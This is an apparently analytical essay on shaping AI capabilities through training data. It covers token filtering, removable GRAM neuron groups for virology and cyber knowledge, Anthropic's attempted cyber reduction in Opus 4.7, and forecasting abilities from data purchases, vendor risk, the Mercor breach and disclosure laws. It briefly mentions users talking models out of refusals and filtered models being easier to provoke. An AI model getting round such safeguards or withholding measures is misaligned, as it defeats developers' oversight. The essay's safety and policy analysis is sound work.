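Deleting whole documents is imprecise. If a long profile of a scientist contains two dangerous sentences, the developer must either delete the whole profile or keep the sentences. Models can learn from such fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens from the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the rest of biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

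Rathi and Radford express the effect as wasted compute. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. After document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Compute grows roughly with the square of model size when developers increase data in proportion, so these unfiltered models would have about 21 million and 330 million parameters. The study included no model as small as 21 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure probably relies on extending a trend line beyond the models they trained.

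Other tests support the result without relying on that extrapolation. The largest token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Their answers to common health questions scored about a tenth as high for correctness as those of models trained on unfiltered data.

The effect also grew with model size, which is encouraging because one might expect a larger model to learn more from whatever the filter missed. But the largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model.

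A filter also produces one fixed model, which is inconvenient if a vaccine laboratory needs the virology that the public version lacks. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a method that the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. GRAM adds a removable group of artificial neurons for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text updates only the virology group. A developer can later delete that group or keep it for trusted users.

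The researchers trained a model with four such groups, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language. Switching each group on or off gives 16 versions of the model, which would otherwise take 16 training runs. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model that it sells, and says it may never do so.

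### Reducing cyber skill in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic tried to hold back one ability in Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model it released in April 2026, a week after announcing Mythos Preview. It wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means lowering them while leaving others alone. It did not describe the method.

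The measured effect was small at best. According to the security blogger jcmunera, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1 percent on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, while Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent. Opus 4.7's score was slightly below that of the previous model, Opus 4.6. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator thezvi also read Anthropic's system card as showing that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 had about the same cyber skill.

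Opus 4.7 improved at coding, scoring 64.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, nearly 10 percent higher than Opus 4.6, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7 with coding, visual reasoning improvements* (2026). Programmers who improve usually also get better at finding flaws, so a flat cyber score might mean that Anthropic cancelled a gain that better coding would otherwise have brought.

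It might also mean that there was little gain for the attempted reduction to cancel. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives the model 157 on an index of general capability, only one point more than Opus 4.6. The gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview doesn't show whether the reduction worked either, because Mythos Preview was the stronger model in general. A fair test would compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the attempted reduction.

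Anthropic did not rely on the reduction. It released Opus 4.7 with software that blocks high-risk cyber requests, and invited security professionals to apply to a verification programme. In September, it released Opus 5.5, the first Opus model to launch with cyber safeguards similar to those on the more powerful Fable 5.1. If withholding tasks had kept the Opus models weak at hacking, they would presumably not have needed such strong safeguards.

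### Separable facts and shared skills

Withholding data should work best when an ability depends on facts that appear in few documents and that a model cannot easily work out from the rest. One example is knowing which mutations let a particular virus spread through the air. A model trained without the papers that list these mutations can't deduce them from unrelated text, and leaving those papers out does little harm to unrelated skills such as French or accounting.

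O'Brien's team draws a similar line between knowledge and general tendencies. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of pretraining, and some of their models became easier to provoke into bad behaviour, even after safety training. One explanation is that a model needs to have seen some toxic language to recognise and avoid it. A model can also learn rudeness from almost any text, whereas instructions for growing a particular virus appear in only a few papers. Rathi and Radford did not see this problem when they removed medical knowledge. Their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did.

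Withholding data is less likely to prevent a model from learning to find software flaws than from learning virology, because examples that teach the skill are widespread, as they are for rudeness. Even if a filter removed every pull request that repairs a security flaw, millions of ordinary repairs would probably remain, and a model learns from them to notice when a program does something its author didn't intend. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove most examples of debugging, and few customers would want the resulting model.

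GRAM's success with cybersecurity may not contradict this, because the researchers measured only how well the model predicted text. A model without the cybersecurity group might poorly predict articles about hacking but still detect that a program reads past the end of a list. Anthropic itself warns that some sensitive abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

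Exploiting a flaw may be easier to prevent than finding one. Getting past a specific defence in a modern browser can depend on tricks that relatively few documents describe, and most models fail to get past such defences. Filtering out those documents might delay a model's ability to exploit flaws, but a strong programmer can rediscover some of the tricks by experiment, and defenders need to know them too.

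Biology also requires more than facts, since working out why an experiment failed takes general scientific reasoning, which developers are paying experts to teach. Sceptics of filtering, some of whom work at AI companies, think that removing only the directly dangerous text achieves little in a capable model, and that removing enough would ruin the model for legitimate science. Supporters answer that nobody has published the experiments on large models that would prove this. They also point out that few people need advanced virology, so a developer could give most users a filtered model and train a second version for registered biologists.

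Both sides may be right about different models. A filter that keeps a small offline model from learning a subject could make little difference to a large one that can search, read and reason for hours. I expect filtering to help less as models get better at research, even if the filters keep improving.

### Adding the data back

Anyone can download an openly released model and train it further, including on the material the developer left out. Critics can therefore object that filtering an open model's training data only postpones the problem.

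O'Brien and colleagues concede much of this. Their further training used 300 million tokens, only about 1/1,800 of the original training, and someone who can train a model for a hundred steps can usually train it for several thousand. They think obtaining good data would be harder. The harmless collection they used, together with its test questions, cost its creators more than $200,000. Real weapons information would presumably be harder to collect, and people who already had it would need the model less.

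Making the missing knowledge harder to restore is worthwhile if most people who might misuse a model have little money or expertise. It does much less against a government or a well-funded group. Anyone who restores the knowledge can also publish the altered model for everyone else, and developers can't recall a model once people have copied it. A filter on an open model therefore has to hold up against the most determined person who downloads it.

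A developer that keeps its model on its own computers faces less risk from this, since it decides who may train the model and on what. For such a developer, a filter is mainly useful as a second line of defence. If a user talks the model out of a refusal, or a thief copies its weights, the model contains less knowledge that could be used to do harm.

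## Can outsiders tell from data purchases which abilities are coming?

A developer has to obtain tasks before it can train a model on them, so its orders might reveal what the next model will do better. Governments could use this warning to prepare safety tests, and workers could learn that a developer was about to train models in their field. Competitors would like to know too. But outsiders rarely see the orders. They see job advertisements, company announcements, and the documents that developers publish with a model.

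### Job advertisements and vendor deals

Advertisements for annotators are usually the earliest and most specific public sign of which abilities are coming. They name a profession and a rate of pay, so radiologists or tax accountants can see that somebody wants their knowledge. They seldom name the developer and may not name the vendor either. According to 凤凰网, Katya, a former content marketer whom Josh Dzieza interviewed, saw an offer of copywriting work at $45 an hour or more from a company called Crossing Hurdles. She learned that the work was for Mercor only when she clicked on the offer.

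Contractors see more than applicants do, but often not enough to work out the purpose of their work. In a later job, Katya rated real chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. The developer might have been building a language tutor, or it might have been trying to make its chatbot follow instructions better, using conversations from wherever it had many users. Outsiders also can't tell from an advertisement whether the work is for training or testing, or whether the project will last.

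Outsiders can tell from vendors' sales that demand is growing, but not which fields it is for. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to over $450 million that September, but any mixture of fields could have produced that growth.

News of a specific kind of purchase is a more useful clue to coming abilities. In August 2026, according to Sina's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据* (2026), Mercor was looking to buy code, emails, Slack messages, shared files and video-meeting recordings from closed or acquired start-ups, offering up to several hundred thousand dollars. These records show how colleagues divide up work and settle disagreements, so the eventual buyers may want models that can work in a team. Outsiders can learn little from them about which profession the models would join.

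### Hiring, partnerships and system cards

A developer that hires permanent staff to produce data in a field probably expects to need that data for years. A permanent opening for a biologist on a data team is therefore a stronger sign of commitment than an advertisement for a month of contract work. But the biologist might write safety tests, and outsiders can't see what the team produces.

When an AI company partners with a software company, outsiders can see which product is involved. Anthropic, for example, partnered with Benchling, which makes software used in biology laboratories. But companies also form partnerships just to connect their products or sell them together, so the announcement alone doesn't show that any training will take place.

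System cards are published when a model is released, too late to forecast what that model can do. Their descriptions of training data are mostly vague, but a specific one can help forecast what the next model can do. For instance, after OpenAI said it had directly trained GPT-5.3-Codex to find software vulnerabilities, outsiders had good reason to expect more such training in its successors.

### From Project Mercury to GPT-5.2

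In October 2025 Bloomberg reported on Mercury, the project in which more than 100 former investment bankers built financial models for OpenAI. Someone who read the report might have predicted, correctly, that OpenAI's next model would be better at this work. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.2 that December, it reported a score of 68.4 percent on an internal test of spreadsheet tasks for junior investment bankers, up from 59.1 percent for GPT-5.1.

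The order of events does not show that Mercury caused the gain. GPT-5.2 also improved at skills bankers would not have taught it. The same announcement reported that its score on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath rose from 31.0 to 40.3 percent, the same 9.3-point gain as on the banking tasks. Its score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, rose from 17.6 to 52.9 percent. A forecaster could have predicted better spreadsheets from this general trend without knowing about Mercury.

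The timing is also tight. If 100 bankers each built one financial model a week, they would have produced about 700 between Bloomberg's report and the release of GPT-5.2, and OpenAI would have had to finish training before it could use the last of them. The project had started before Bloomberg found out about it, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the bankers' work reached GPT-5.2. OpenAI might even have used some of it to build the test, in which case Mercury would explain why OpenAI could measure the gain, but not why GPT-5.2 improved.

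News of a data purchase should change a forecast less when models already improve in that field through training on other fields. For example, a field might have a 70 percent chance of a large improvement next year if developers buy no data for it, and an 85 percent chance if they buy heavily. News of heavy buying then adds 15 points at most. In a field where training on other fields helps little, the chances might be 10 percent without purchases and 60 percent with them, so the same news could add up to 50 points. Purchases are therefore most informative about unusual work, such as operating a specialised hospital system, and least informative about fields like mathematics and coding, where models improve for many reasons.

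### Abilities that nobody appears to buy

A lack of visible purchases is poor evidence that an ability isn't coming, partly because developers can produce data themselves. In April 2026 Meta began recording its employees' clicks, keystrokes and screens to train its models. An internal memo said the models had trouble with things like "choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts", according to Straight Arrow's *Private data leaked after Meta tracks employees’ keystrokes to train AI*. Few public documents identify a targeted weakness so exactly. But Meta didn't need to advertise for annotators or sign a contract with a vendor, and outsiders know about the programme because of leaks. Meta later paused it after exposing some of the recordings inside the company.

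Models can also write tasks or assemble them from public code, as with SWE-rebench. An outsider might notice a developer downloading a lot of public code, but every developer does that.

An ability can also develop as a by-product, as Anthropic says happened with Claude Opus 5's cyber skills. If that account is accurate, someone watching for purchases of hacking tasks would have seen none and might have concluded that the model would be harmless. For a government, this is the most serious problem with purchase signals, because the dangerous abilities it most needs warning about are also the ones developers have the most reason to avoid buying data for openly.

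### What vendors learn about their customers

Data vendors see much more than the public does of which abilities AI developers are working on. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that this makes vendors a security risk. Successful vendors work with developers during training to design the systems that supply the right data at the right time, and so learn about the developers' models and "the specific capabilities they are attempting to improve".

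Hovde describes three ways a foreign competitor could benefit. It could invest in an American vendor and obtain valuable datasets or trade secrets. American developers could become dependent on vendors it controls, which could then give them corrupted data or cut off their supply in some field. Or its vendors could dominate the world market, and the United States would no longer see what other countries are buying.

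She wants the government to make foreign investors in American annotation companies report their investments to CFIUS, the committee that reviews such deals for security risks. The Commerce Department would watch for vendors under a competitor's control and could block them from supplying sensitive projects. She would leave most other foreign trade alone, because developers need varied data, and she would rather Indian vendors depend on American customers than on Chinese ones.

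The paper gives no example of a foreign government using a vendor in this way, so its argument depends on what vendors know and what a rival could gain. Developers evidently worry about what vendors know, since several of Meta's rivals pulled back from Scale AI after Meta invested in it. Vendors value this knowledge too. In a 2025 lawsuit, Scale AI accused a former executive of taking more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies about a large customer, to his new job at Mercor, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025).

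Information can cross borders through shared vendors as well as through ownership. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and wants Chinese developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. If it wins them, its staff would know something about the priorities of both American and Chinese companies. Either country could benefit, depending on which employees shared what they knew.

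### The Mercor breach

In March 2026, hackers broke into Mercor. A group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free library that many companies use to connect their software to AI services, and the code collected login credentials from systems that installed the library. Mercor told affected contractors in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data.

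The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The Record reported that the gang claimed hundreds of gigabytes. Mercor did not answer Fortune's questions about the claim.

The thieves stole contractors' personal information, but it is unclear how much they learned about customers. Nolan called it unconfirmed that they had obtained customers' datasets and details of secret AI projects, as some reports claimed. After its investigation, Mercor (2026) said the impact on customer information was "very limited" because many customers use their own platforms for the work.

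That explanation may be incomplete. Contractors have filed at least seven class-action lawsuits alleging that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers, according to Bindley (2026) in the Wall Street Journal. A screenshot of someone working on a customer's platform could reveal a task that Mercor didn't keep in its own records. Mercor disputes the lawsuits' claims.

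Meta suspended its work with Mercor within days, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta ended the relationship after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor wrote in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor doesn't count Meta among them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still customers in July, according to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. Perhaps they decided that little of value had leaked, or couldn't easily get as many experts elsewhere.

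Kannegieter reports in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the thieves allegedly offered the data for $1 million, without exclusive rights. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1 million a day, so if the files contained a good share of their work, a buyer would have got it for a tiny fraction of its cost. Kannegieter expects such offers to tempt Chinese developers, though he acknowledges that outsiders don't know how much annotated data was in the files. He proposes government help with cybersecurity for important data companies, which would have been more relevant here than a review of foreign investment.

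The breach does show the risk of having rival developers share one vendor, since a single intrusion could expose what several of them are trying to improve. A developer can divide its orders among vendors so that each breach would reveal less, but breaches would then happen more often. If each vendor has an independent 5 percent chance of a serious breach in a year, a developer that uses five has a 23 percent chance of having some of its data exposed.

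### What the law requires developers to publish

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. They must complete the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) before putting a model on the EU market. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models put on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to datos.gob.es (2025).

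The summary's main purpose is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The AI Office (2025), the part of the Commission responsible for the form, says in its slides that the summary should be comprehensive "rather than technically detailed" and take account of trade secrets. The form therefore sorts data mostly by origin, with headings for public datasets, private data from third parties, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data. A set of legal tasks from a vendor would probably come under private data, where a general description is enough. Developers give the amount of text only in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the reported amount would not reveal an order of 2,000 expert tasks.

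California's training-data law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, comes closer to showing outsiders which abilities are coming. Developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use must post a high-level summary of the datasets used in training, which the law defines to include testing and fine-tuning. The summary must say whether any datasets were bought or licensed and how they serve the system's intended purpose. But a developer could probably comply by writing that it had bought some data to improve professional skills, without naming a profession. The law also exempts systems built for national security, military or defence purposes that only federal bodies can use, so it would reveal little about the models discussed in the military section.

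Neither law has a category for training environments. The tasks and rubrics that come with an environment probably count as data, and a developer might report the model's own attempts as synthetic data. But the environment itself is software, so a developer could spend $300,000 on a copy of Slack and plausibly leave it out of its summary. Both laws also apply when a model is released, so the summaries can at best help forecast the next one.

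### The case for disclosing more

A useful disclosure would come before training finishes and list the fields in which a developer is buying tasks and roughly how much it is spending on each. With a few months' notice, a safety institute could prepare tests for a field where it had none, and a professional association could tell its members what to expect. Developers would object that the list is one of their most valuable secrets, because a competitor could copy their priorities without paying for the research behind them, and vendors could raise prices once they knew what a buyer wanted most.

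Publishing the list could also be dangerous. If it showed a large entry for virology, people with bad intentions would know which model to try, and thieves would know which vendor to attack. Leaving dangerous fields off the public list doesn't fully solve this, because a developer's total spending might reveal that something was missing.

Developers could instead report their data purchases to a government body in confidence. This would help safety testing more than it would help workers, who would still have to watch job advertisements for signs of which abilities are coming. The body would hold every developer's plans in one place, so a breach there could be worse than the one at Mercor. It could limit the damage by recording only the broad field of each purchase and roughly how much was spent. A thief would then learn that a company was spending heavily on biology, but would not get the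 tasks themselves.
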